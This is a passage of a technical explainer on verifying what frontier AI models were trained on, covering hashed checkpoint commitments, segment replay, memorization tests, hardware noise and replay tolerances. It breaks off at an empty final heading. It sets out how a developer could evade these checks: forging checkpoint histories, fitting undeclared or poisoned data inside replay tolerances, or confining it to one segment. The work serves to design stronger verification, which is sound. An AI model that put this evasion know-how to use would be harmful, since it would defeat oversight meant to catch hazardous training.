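# Checkpoint frequency, disclosure and retention for verifying frontier training runs

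## What can checkpoints show about training data?

Training-data verification is an outside party's check of what a developer says it trained an AI model on. Outsiders mostly know only what the developer publishes about the data. One way to check uses checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the developer saves during training. If the developer fixes the contents of each checkpoint when saving it, so that it cannot alter them later, an outsider can pick a stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeat it on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the second checkpoint. Any undeclared data must enter between two checkpoints, so this check depends a good deal on how far apart they are.

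OpenAI made this kind of claim in August 2025, when it released a language model with open weights, which anyone may download and modify. In the model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, OpenAI wrote that it had "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous knowledge about biology, using the same filters as for its earlier model GPT-4o. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) reported the claim alongside a comment from Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. Biderman said the big companies could certainly do this, "and who knows if they do it".

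Researchers at Anthropic filtered a training set by having a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) score every document for harmfulness, removing those above a threshold, and training a model from scratch on the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs use some basic form of this method. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Their models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. Developers sometimes cite filtering to justify releasing weights openly, as Britain's AI Security Institute noted in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Outsiders have reason to check these claims, because nobody can recall open weights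 and a false claim can do lasting damage.

A newer case shows how little outsiders can learn about training data from the released model alone. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its latest open model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. An outsider who tested only the released model would find it very capable at hacking and could not tell from that whether Moonshot had removed anything. Outsiders also cannot be sure which stage of training the removal affected. It was presumably post-training, the later stage that shapes a finished base model, because the Kimi blog announcement describes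 K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training.

In a claim like OpenAI's, the developer says that it used only certain documents and that those documents contain nothing hazardous. A verifier with access to the documents can test for hazardous content directly by running its own classifier over them. Checkpoints are relevant to whether the list of documents is complete.

### Pretraining and the full training state

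A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining, the first large stage of training, sets these numbers by making the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large amount of text. The weights start random. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and computes a gradient g for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Code called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights.

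The most common optimizer, Adam, does not use the latest gradient alone. For every weight it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square, and updates them at each step:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers a little below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also applies a correction that matters mainly in the early steps. Two runs with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a plan for monitoring large training runs through the chips that execute them, therefore includes the optimizer state in what the developer must save. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent scheme for checking training, likewise defines the training state as the weights plus any optimizer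 state the run needs to resume.

Strictly speaking, a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. A full training state also includes the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the random seeds, all of which are needed to resume the run exactly.

The example run used from here on is hypothetical. It trains a model with 400 billion parameters for 1,000,000 steps over 60 days, with 15 million tokens in each step. Each step takes about 5.2 seconds, so a thousand steps take about 86 minutes and use 15 billion tokens. At 4 bytes per number, the weights take up 1.6 terabytes. Adam's two averages take up 1.6 terabytes each, so a full training state is about 4.8 terabytes. By the same arithmetic, K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, would need about 36 terabytes.

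The same number of steps between checkpoints can cover very different amounts of data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small model, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their whole run used about 8.8 billion tokens, fewer than the example run uses in 1,000 steps.

### Why the final weights and a full repeat both fall short

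An auditor who has only the finished weights has no list of the documents used to train the model. A table in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shows that an open-weight release includes the parameters and architecture but not the training data, training procedure or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The auditor can question the model about pathogens, but Choi and colleagues warn that developers can hide a model's capabilities from such tests.

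A training history that the developer supplies afterwards does not prove what data the model was trained on, because the developer can make one up. The crudest forgery that Choi and colleagues mention is to claim that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. A verifier would quickly detect this, since trained weights do not look random. With more effort, a developer could invent a plausible series of intermediate checkpoints leading from a random start to the real final weights, and pair it with a list of innocuous data.

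Repeating the entire example run on the declared data, the obvious remedy, would occupy a cluster as large as the original for another 60 days. Choi and colleagues note that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together spend on training. Shavit adds three other obstacles. The developer would probably refuse to hand over its data, weights and settings. Tiny hardware-level differences in arithmetic make two repetitions of the same run drift apart, so even an honest developer's model would fail to match. A determined cheat might also have prepared a false training history that ends in the same weights.

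Repeating a few short stretches of training avoids most of the compute needed to repeat the whole run, and the drift over a short stretch is small. The idea comes from Proof-of-Learning, a scheme Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle who owns a model. The model's trainer can prove ownership by producing the intermediate steps, which a thief does not have. Checking training data is harder. A thief gains only if forging the history costs less than training the model, but a developer hiding its data already has the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to keep the data hidden.

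### Commitments and replay

Short stretches help only if the developer cannot tailor the checkpoints to the question after hearing it. Cryptographic hashes prevent that. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The widely used function SHA-256 turns even a 4.8-terabyte training state into 32 bytes. If the developer gives the verifier those 32 bytes on the day it saves the state, it commits to the saved weights and cannot later present different weights as the ones it saved. The verifier cannot work out the weights from the hash.

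A Merkle tree extends this to many files at once. Suppose a developer has four files, A, B, C and D, and hashes each of them to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f. It then hashes e and f together to get the root, and publishes only that. If a verifier later asks to see C, the developer supplies C, d and e. The verifier computes c from C, f from c and d, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with the published root. If the developer has changed even one character of C, the two roots will differ. The verifier never sees A, B or D, only hashes derived from them. For 1,000 files, the developer would need to supply about ten hashes with the requested file, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below.

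The scheme involves two parties. The developer trains the model and makes the claims; papers often call it the prover. The verifier checks them, and may be a regulator, an auditor, an international body or another state. What the developer declares is the training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. With the example run and a commitment every 1,000 steps, a check would go like this:

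1. Before training, the developer commits to its data and settings. Every 1,000 steps it hashes the full training state and sends the hash to the verifier.
2. Once the commitments are in, the verifier draws some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two consecutive committed checkpoints.
3. For each drawn segment the developer produces the starting state, the declared batches and the ending state, and the verifier checks all of them against the hashes.
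4. The verifier loads the starting state, trains through the declared batches, and compares the outcome with the ending state.

The last step is to replay the drawn segments on their declared batches. If the developer mixed undeclared text into one of them, the replay will end in a different state from the one the developer committed to. The developer cannot substitute a state that matches the replay, because the hash would no longer match. Committing to a false state in advance would also be difficult. Each segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended, so the developer would have to jump from the false state back to the real model at some later point, and a replay of the segment containing that jump would fail.

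Hardware noise determines how far a replay must differ from the reported checkpoint before the verifier can call the difference cheating. If the verifier can make the replay bit-exact, so that it reproduces the next checkpoint identically, comparing hashes is enough. Otherwise the verifier needs the checkpoint itself and a tolerance, which is the largest difference it accepts as noise. A small enough addition to the training data could change the checkpoint by less than the tolerance.

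Shavit points out that committing to the data early also prevents the developer from composing a false dataset that leads to the final weights, because the developer does not yet know what those weights will be. This works less well when the data are generated during training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task.

Replay covers only the run the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing power from establishing that no large undeclared uses exist. A developer that trained a second model in a hidden data centre would pass every replay of the first. Finding the data centre requires other means, such as chip tracking, whistleblowers or intelligence work.

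### The covert adversary

Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Such a check may still be worth having, depending on the kind of cheater it has to stop. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell described a party that will break the rules in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this was a fair picture of much commercial and political behaviour. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, assumes a developer of this type, so the chance of detection only has to be high enough to make cheating not worth the risk, which may be far below certainty.

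A rough calculation shows that detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. If cheating brings a gain G when it goes unnoticed and a loss L when it is detected, and the chance of detection is p, then cheating is worthwhile on average only when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive.

That chance comes from the verifier's random draws. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking the training of scientific models, derives the odds of catching a run in which the developer fabricated a share s of the segments and the verifier replays k of them. The odds are at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. The same formula applies to undeclared data if every replay of an affected segment exposes it, which is an optimistic assumption. If the verifier of the example run can replay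 1% of all steps, or 10 of the 1,000 segments, a developer that used undeclared data in 200 segments faces an 89% chance of detection. With 50 affected segments the chance is 40%, and with one it is 1%. Random draws alone therefore deter a developer who needs to spread undeclared data over much of the run, but do little to deter one who can fit it all into a single 86-minute segment.

Deterrence also requires that violators actually be penalized. A domestic regulator can impose fines or bring criminal charges. Between states, the loss L is harder to determine, and a government that badly wants a military capability may assign G a very high value. Occasional failures by honest runs weaken deterrence further, because an accused developer can blame the hardware, and nobody will attach a heavy penalty to a test that honest developers sometimes fail.

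### Committing, storing and showing

Discussions of verification often conflate how often the developer commits to a training state by hashing it, how often it keeps the state on disk, and how often it shows a state to anyone. A statement such as "the developer checkpoints every hour" doesn't specify which of these happens every hour. In the simplest version of the scheme by Choi and colleagues, all three happen equally often because the developer saves a checkpoint after every segment and gives the verifier the whole series. But the frequencies can differ. In the example run, 1,000 commitments take up 32 kilobytes, while the 1,000 corresponding states would fill 4.8 petabytes. With 10 replays, the verifier needs at most 20 of those states, and it may need to see them only inside a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of machines that both sides accept.

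Nguyen and colleagues separate the three in practice. Their developer saves a checkpoint for every segment and, at the end of each epoch (one full pass through the data), commits to all the epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root on a public ledger. Segments are then drawn using a random value generated only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on the ledger. The developer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest. This cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping everything, and replaying the drawn segments of a submission took under 1.5 seconds.

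Those models had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, around a million times fewer than the model in the example run. Large pretraining runs may pass over most of their data only about once, so the design's rule of keeping one epoch on disk would mean keeping the whole run. A frontier version would need a shorter window. If states were drawn once a day, the developer of the example run would hold 16 or 17 at a time, about 80 terabytes, plus the drawn ones.

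A developer can also store states less often than it commits to them, but it may then have to recreate deleted ones. Suppose it commits every 1,000 steps but keeps only every tenth state, and the verifier draws the segment from step 7,000 to step 8,000. The developer has to retrain from the last state it kept, the start of the run, to recreate the state at step 7,000. If its hardware repeats training bit for bit, the recreated state will match the old hash and the check can proceed. Otherwise, the hashes won't match even if the developer is honest, and the commitment to the deleted state is useless for replay.

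More frequent commitments make segments shorter, which reduces both the compute needed for one replay and the amount of data that a developer could slip into a single segment. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 300 million tokens to try to put biological knowledge back into their filtered models. In the example run, that many tokens would fill 20 steps, which is under two minutes of training and 2% of a 1,000-step segment. The models in that study were far smaller, so the figure is little guide to how much hazardous text a 400-billion-parameter model would need, but it indicates the scale of addition that a verifier might have to notice.

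## What traces does undeclared data leave between checkpoints?

Training on undeclared text changes the model. A verifier can look for that change in how well the model predicts particular documents, how far the weights move over a segment, and how much a replay differs from the checkpoint the developer reported. Choi and colleagues built a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Data around these traces and tested it on small runs to which they had added data themselves. Those runs still supply much of the direct evidence.

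### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

The protocol starts before training, with the dataset. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes end to end, appends a number of its own choosing and hashes the whole string:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is the hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The result, s, is the seed for two public random-number generators. One generates the starting weights, and the other shuffles the documents into the order in which training must use them. The developer keeps the last documents in that order out of training and uses them as the validation set.

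Under this rule the developer cannot pick a convenient starting point or order. Changing one character in one document gives a different seed and an unrelated order. A developer that trained on hazardous text and later wanted to present an innocuous dataset instead would need one whose hashes happened to generate an order that fits the real checkpoints, and the best known way to find one is guessing. Because it has to commit to its data early, the developer also cannot design batches that push the weights towards a chosen target. The verifier can recompute the seed from the document hashes alone, without reading the documents.

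Baker and colleagues call random ordering a powerful defence, but say it is only feasible to a limited extent when the developer deliberately orders its data, as in a curriculum.

The seed rule gives the verifier a list of data that the developer can't replace afterwards. A developer could follow the rule exactly for the declared dataset and still train on other documents, so the other checks have to test whether the list is complete.

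### Checks on every segment

Replay costs too much to use on every segment, so the protocol begins with cheaper checks. The main one relies on the fact that a language model predicts a document slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

The loss measures how badly a model with weights W predicts a text. M is the average loss on validation text, which the model has not seen, minus the loss on document d, so M is positive when the model predicts d better than unseen text. Wᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment i, and the memorization delta, ΔM, is the change in M over that segment. If the validation loss stays at 3.0 while the loss on d falls from 3.0 to 2.9, ΔM is 0.1.

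In the GPT-2 runs, memorization of a segment's documents was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the segment, and then faded. Pythia, a family of public models from EleutherAI with a published data order, showed the same pattern at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

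A verifier can use the delta to check the declared order of the data. It samples perhaps 1% of the documents in a segment and counts how many have a delta above the median for training documents in general. If the model did not train on these documents in this segment, about half should be above the median. With 1,000 sampled documents, chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so a count of 600 would be very strong evidence that the model did train on them there. This check exposes invented checkpoints. In experiments with GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, false checkpoints made by averaging the weights of two real ones did not show the jump in memorization. Two checkpoints for each pass over the data are enough for the order check.

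A closely related test appears to have found a wrong data declaration in a public model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a finished model predicts its later training examples better than its earlier ones. The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it is clearly detectable over enough examples, and it held in Pythia and OLMo models of up to 12 billion parameters. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its predictions matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). However, that error involved the whole dataset, a far larger discrepancy than some extra text in one segment.

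The verifier also makes two simpler measurements. It checks that the validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, and it computes the weight change ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, the straight-line distance between consecutive checkpoints over all the weights. A segment is suspicious if the weights moved much further in it than in neighbouring segments. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another, the weight change jumped at the join.

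### Replay, and what the protocol costs

Every segment that fails a check goes on a list for replay, and the verifier adds some segments at random. The random ones matter because a developer that added data to every segment would raise the whole curve of weight changes, so no single segment would stand out.

A replay starts from Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared batches and arrives at weights Ŵᵢ. The replay error compares the two endpoints:

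error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the replayed weights and the reported ones, divided by the average distance the two versions moved from the starting checkpoint. If each moved a distance of 10 and they ended 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below the tolerance. Otherwise, it can replay the segment several more times to see whether the reported checkpoint is still an outlier.

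Choi and colleagues estimate that the new checks, excluding replay, take 1.3% of the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size: the segment's own documents at the checkpoint before it, the same documents at the checkpoint after it, a random set of other training documents, and validation documents. They assume that measuring loss takes a third as much compute as training on the same text, which gives 4 × 1% ÷ 3. For the example run, the checks would take about 19 hours on the original cluster, and replaying ten of the 1,000 segments would take another 14.

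Replay needs only the states at either end of each sampled segment, but the checks that take little compute need the weights of every checkpoint. In the example run, that means 1,000 copies of 1.6 terabytes each. If the developer deletes most states and keeps only their hashes, someone has to run these checks during training.

### Why memorization tests miss added text

A verifier can compute the memorization delta only for documents it knows about, which are the declared ones. When a developer adds undeclared text and leaves the declared data in place, the model still trains on every declared document, so their deltas look normal. Choi and colleagues state that this check cannot detect additions. Liu and Sharma later used it as a baseline for their own system and found that it could not reliably detect added sequences. They likewise explain that a model can memorize all the declared data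 in the right order and still have trained on something else.

Memorization does put a limit on omissions. Take the validation documents and find the value that separates the lowest tenth of their deltas from the rest. Few documents that the model trained on will have a delta that low. A document that the developer declared but left out behaves like a validation document, so it has a 10% chance of falling in that range. If the developer left out a share κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the declared documents should fall there. The verifier therefore computes

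λ = (share of the segment's documents in the low range) ÷ (share of validation documents in the low range)

and can conclude that κ is at most λ. If 0.5% of the sampled documents fall in the range, λ is 0.005 ÷ 0.1, and at most 5% of the declared data can be missing.

This bound loosens as the interval between checkpoints grows, but it still works well at wide intervals. On the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, an honest segment gave a λ of about 0.05 even when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. The bound was not tight at all for the smallest Pythia model.

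Omissions matter even to a verifier who only worries about hazardous additions, because the amount of declared text omitted limits how much undeclared text could have replaced it. But at frontier scale, even a small percentage is a lot of text. In the example run, a 5,000-step segment contains 75 billion tokens, and 5% of that is 3.75 billion, more than twelve times the most that O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to restore the filtered biology knowledge.

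### The experiments with added data

In their main test, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on web text for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens. They added undeclared data to one segment, either the first, the tenth or the last. The added data was either 50% more web text from the same collection or 5% more data from GitHub, which was mostly code. They repeated everything with four random seeds and ran an honest version for comparison. A similar test on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with five seeds, added 1/32 more data from the same source.

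| Run | Undeclared data in one segment | Memorization test | Weight change | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 50% more web text (about 246 million tokens) | No difference | Spike | Clear gap |
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 5% more, from GitHub (about 25 million tokens) | No difference | Spike | Clear gap |
| Pythia, 70M parameters | 1/32 more from the same source (about 65 million tokens) | Not reported | Spike in the middle of training | Clear gap |

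Replay worked best. In each case, the reported weights differed more from the replayed weights than honest repeats differed from each other. The weight change was a less reliable sign. For Pythia, the researchers report a spike only when the attacked segment was in the middle of the run, not when it was first or last.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the extra data is used for extra training steps. If every step pushed the weights in the same direction, 50% more steps would move them 50% farther. If the directions were random, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the weights would move 22% farther. Real training presumably lies somewhere in between. By the same reasoning, 1/32 more data would increase the distance by between 1.6% and 3.1%, and to notice that, the verifier must know quite precisely how far the weights should have moved. In the published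 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues say that estimating the expected distance may itself require retraining some segments and interpolating between them.

The GitHub result is the more interesting one for claims about filtering, since a tenth as much added data still produced a spike. Text of a kind that is rare in the declared data presumably pulls the weights in directions they otherwise hardly move. It is hard to tell how far this applies to hazardous material, because code differs from web pages much more than a virology paper differs from the other scientific papers in a typical pretraining set.

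### How the interval dilutes the trace

The 5% addition came to about 25 million tokens. If Choi and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps instead of every 1,000, those tokens would have made up 1% of the segment. Their experiments don't show whether the weight change or the replay error would still have stood out, because the smallest addition they tried was about 3%.

The larger batches of a frontier run dilute the trace much further. In the example run, 25 million tokens are less than two steps of training, or 0.16% of a 1,000-step segment and 0.03% of a 5,000-step one. For them to make up 5% of a segment again, the developer would have to commit to a state every 33 steps, or about every three minutes. This assumes that an addition's share of the segment determines whether it is visible, which is only a guess. Dilution is a problem for replays with a tolerance and for the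 weight-change test, but not for a bit-exact replay, where a single undeclared token would almost always change the hash.

Choi and colleagues report similar limits to their method. They write that it would not detect a developer who adds a modest amount of data within a few segments. The checks that need little compute would not flag those segments, and a few random draws would probably miss them. They also say that the method does not address small-scale additions, so it cannot yet find individual copyrighted works or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. It also does not detect very small changes to the weights.

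### Looking for a suspected kind of text

A verifier that does not know which documents went undeclared may still know what kind of text it is worried about. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trace such text leaves. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has released its data and checkpoints, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents they chose. The official run, which used the same data in the same order everywhere else, served as the comparison. For each pair of similar documents, they flipped a coin to decide which to insert and which to hold back.

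Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with holding the document back. This increase is too small to identify single documents. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-back documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Groups of documents were far easier to detect, and with 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted set.

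The checkpoint interval also matters because the trace fades. After a further 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 68% of the effect remained, falling to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The researchers had checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, so they missed the true peak, and these figures understate how much the effect faded. The exact rates are specific to this one stage, in which the learning rate fell steadily to zero, but a verifier with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart should expect much weaker traces of text from early in a segment than of text from just before a checkpoint.

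Their least expected result was that the altered model also became better at predicting arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, a large archive of scientific preprints. The gain was about 4% per token, larger than the 2% that came from training on a particular paper. Banaei and colleagues warn that someone trying to prove that a model trained on one specific paper could easily mistake this general gain for evidence. But a verifier checking a filtering claim wants to know whether the model trained on a kind of text, and it might detect that using its own documents, if they resemble the hidden ones.

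To check for undeclared data, the verifier would need a second model trained only on the declared data, which a replay produces. If the replayed weights didn't match the developer's checkpoint, the verifier could run both on a collection of, say, pathogen papers and see whether the developer's checkpoint predicted them better. This could help explain a mismatch, though nobody appears to have tested it. The altered model in the OLMo experiment trained on its extra papers over almost 24,000 steps, so the difference after a single segment would probably be smaller.

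*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes another method that works from the weights. It takes a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset) and searches a large pool of candidate texts for a set that, taken together, would push the weights in the direction they moved. The pool does not need to contain the exact training documents, but it must contain similar ones.

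Undeclared data can leave a more direct trace at the very start of training. A language model keeps a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's row hardly changes until the token appears in the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used these untouched rows to check whether public Pythia models had trained on the same data in the same order. In principle, a change in the row of a token absent from the declared batches would point to undeclared text. But most tokens in the Pythia vocabulary appear in the first batch, so the trace is useful only for rare tokens and for checkpoints a few steps apart.

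### Tests on larger models

As of early December 2026, no published work seems to have repeated the 2023 weight-change and replay tests on the pretraining of a larger model. The example run has over 3,000 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model used for most of the results above. Later experiments use somewhat larger models but address slightly different questions.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, looked for backdoors in the fine-tuning of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their verifier repeats a single training step but updates only the model's last layers, which made it up to three times faster than the original step. In most of the models, the gap between the verifier's weights and the developer's widened noticeably once 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2 1B, it took 50% until the researchers included a few more layers in the check. When the developer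 took up to three extra steps on undeclared data but reported only one step, the gap grew more than threefold. Detection got worse when the verifier covered several steps at once, because the layers it left out increasingly differed from the developer's, so this shortcut, at least, depends on very short segments.

Liu and Sharma treat every training step as its own segment, so other steps can't dilute an addition. Their system records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, computed by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed narrow matrix and hashing the result. It then replays a randomly chosen 1% of the steps. When the amount of added text matched what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system caught the additions almost every time. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer. But the researchers spread their additions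 evenly over the run, and with only 1% of steps replayed, an addition confined to one step would nearly always go unnoticed. The system also relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's own machines, which a suspicious verifier may not want to trust.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed the fine-tuning of the largest models so far, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and reproduced all 2,100 steps it evaluated bit for bit. It is designed to audit outside firms that fine-tune a model for a customer. When the researchers removed the part of the record that ties each step to its committed batch, the audit accepted batches that the firm had never committed to. A hash of the weights is therefore not enough, and the commitment must also cover the data for each segment. The paper also tests whether the audit rejects a fabricated update, but on a toy run of 20 steps, and it does not estimate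 how often an auditor would catch one in practice.

*OVIG* used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of steps between the states that the verifier compares. Its check blocked every attack at every spacing. With one step between states, a plain distance test like the one in the replay-error formula also blocked every attack, but it left more room for tampering. However, the attacks manipulated updates rather than adding training text, so the results are of little help in estimating how much undeclared data a segment of a given length could contain.

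## How closely can a stretch of training be repeated?

Rerunning ordinary training does not give exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest, and this noise limits what a verifier can detect with a replay. Engineers can remove the noise entirely, but this slows training, and nobody has publicly shown it on a frontier model.

### Why identical runs drift apart

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, which holds about seven digits. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 10⁸. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶.

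Training involves very long sums, which a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) splits among many small processors. In attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, hundreds of these processors compute pieces of the gradient and add them to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order in which they finish varies from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient calculation ten times on the same inputs, and the largest deviation averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention. When they forced the processors to add in a fixed order, the deviation was zero.

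Changing the chip adds further differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, and NVIDIA's by default do not. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different machines give the same result. Standard training software offers a deterministic mode, but that mode doesn't make training reproducible. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version and the seed, turned on the deterministic settings, and still got different weights on three types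 of NVIDIA GPU.

The differences between the original run and the repeat start in the last digits and then grow. Each step computes its gradient from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference in the weights leads to a different gradient, which makes the next weights differ more.

### The longest usable interval

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how far this goes. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset for 78,000 steps. Then they repeated the training from saved checkpoints, with the same batches and settings, and measured the distance between the original and the repeated weights. They divided it by the distance between two models trained independently, from different random starts and with the data in a different order. On this scale, an error of 1 means that the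 repeat ended as far from the original as an unrelated model would. (The replay error that Choi and colleagues use divides by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so the two scales are not interchangeable.)

After one step the error was about 0.001. After the whole run it was 0.955, so the repeat's weights were almost unrelated to the original's. Deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error only to 0.569 and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger classifier, ResNet-50, these settings didn't reduce the error at all.

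If the errors of single steps were independent and added up, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, from 0.001 after one step to about 0.28 after 78,000. The measured distance was more than three times that. The single-step figure is too coarse for a precise comparison, but the gap is consistent with training amplifying small differences.

Jia and colleagues derive a rule for the tolerance from these two distances:

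largest honest replay error over k steps < tolerance < distance between two independent runs

The tolerance must be above the honest replay error, or an honest developer fails, and below the distance between independent runs, or the verifier accepts a model unrelated to the declared run. The replay error grows with the interval between checkpoints, but the distance between independent runs does not depend on it. Beyond some number of steps, no tolerance meets both conditions, and the verifier learns nothing from replay. Jia and colleagues want the replay error to be far below the distance between independent runs, to leave room to set the tolerance.

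For ResNet-20, checkpoints could be fairly far apart. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, the error was still well below 1. But the right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the interval and settings such as the learning rate, so a regulator could not set one tolerance for every developer. Somebody has to repeat parts of each run to measure how much the results vary when the training is repeated honestly. If the developer does the measuring, it has a reason to make its runs look noisy.

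### What fits inside a tolerance

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who owns a model, so they only needed to tell a repeated run from an unrelated one. A model trained on the declared data plus some undeclared text would be much closer to the replay than an unrelated model. To detect the undeclared text, the verifier must set the tolerance below the shift caused by the smallest addition it cares about.

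The example run gives a rough estimate of how much undeclared text a developer could hide in extra training steps. Suppose the verifier accepts any replay whose final weights differ from the checkpoint by at most 5% of the distance the weights moved during a 1,000-step segment. If all steps push the weights in the same direction, 50 extra steps shift the checkpoint by 5% of that distance, and the developer can hide about 750 million tokens. If the steps point in random directions, n extra steps shift it by √(n/1,000) of that distance. Two extra steps then shift it by 4.5%, and the developer can hide about 30 million tokens. The true figure presumably lies between the two. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 300 million tokens on their filtered models, which is also within that range.

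In both cases the amount that fits is proportional to the interval between commitments, so committing every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 would cut it to about a tenth at the same 5% tolerance. If the noise grows faster than the distance the weights move, shorter segments would also let the verifier lower the tolerance.

The developer can also do this in every segment. Each replay starts from the developer's committed checkpoint, which already contains the effect of earlier additions, so they never count against the tolerance. By staying just inside 5% in all 1,000 segments, a developer could train on between 30 billion and 750 billion undeclared tokens and still pass every replay, no matter how many the verifier ran. *ReplayAudit* gives this kind of slow accumulation as a reason to reject tolerances altogether.

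Later work also found that a dishonest party could fool the original Proof-of-Learning check.

### Recording how the numbers were rounded

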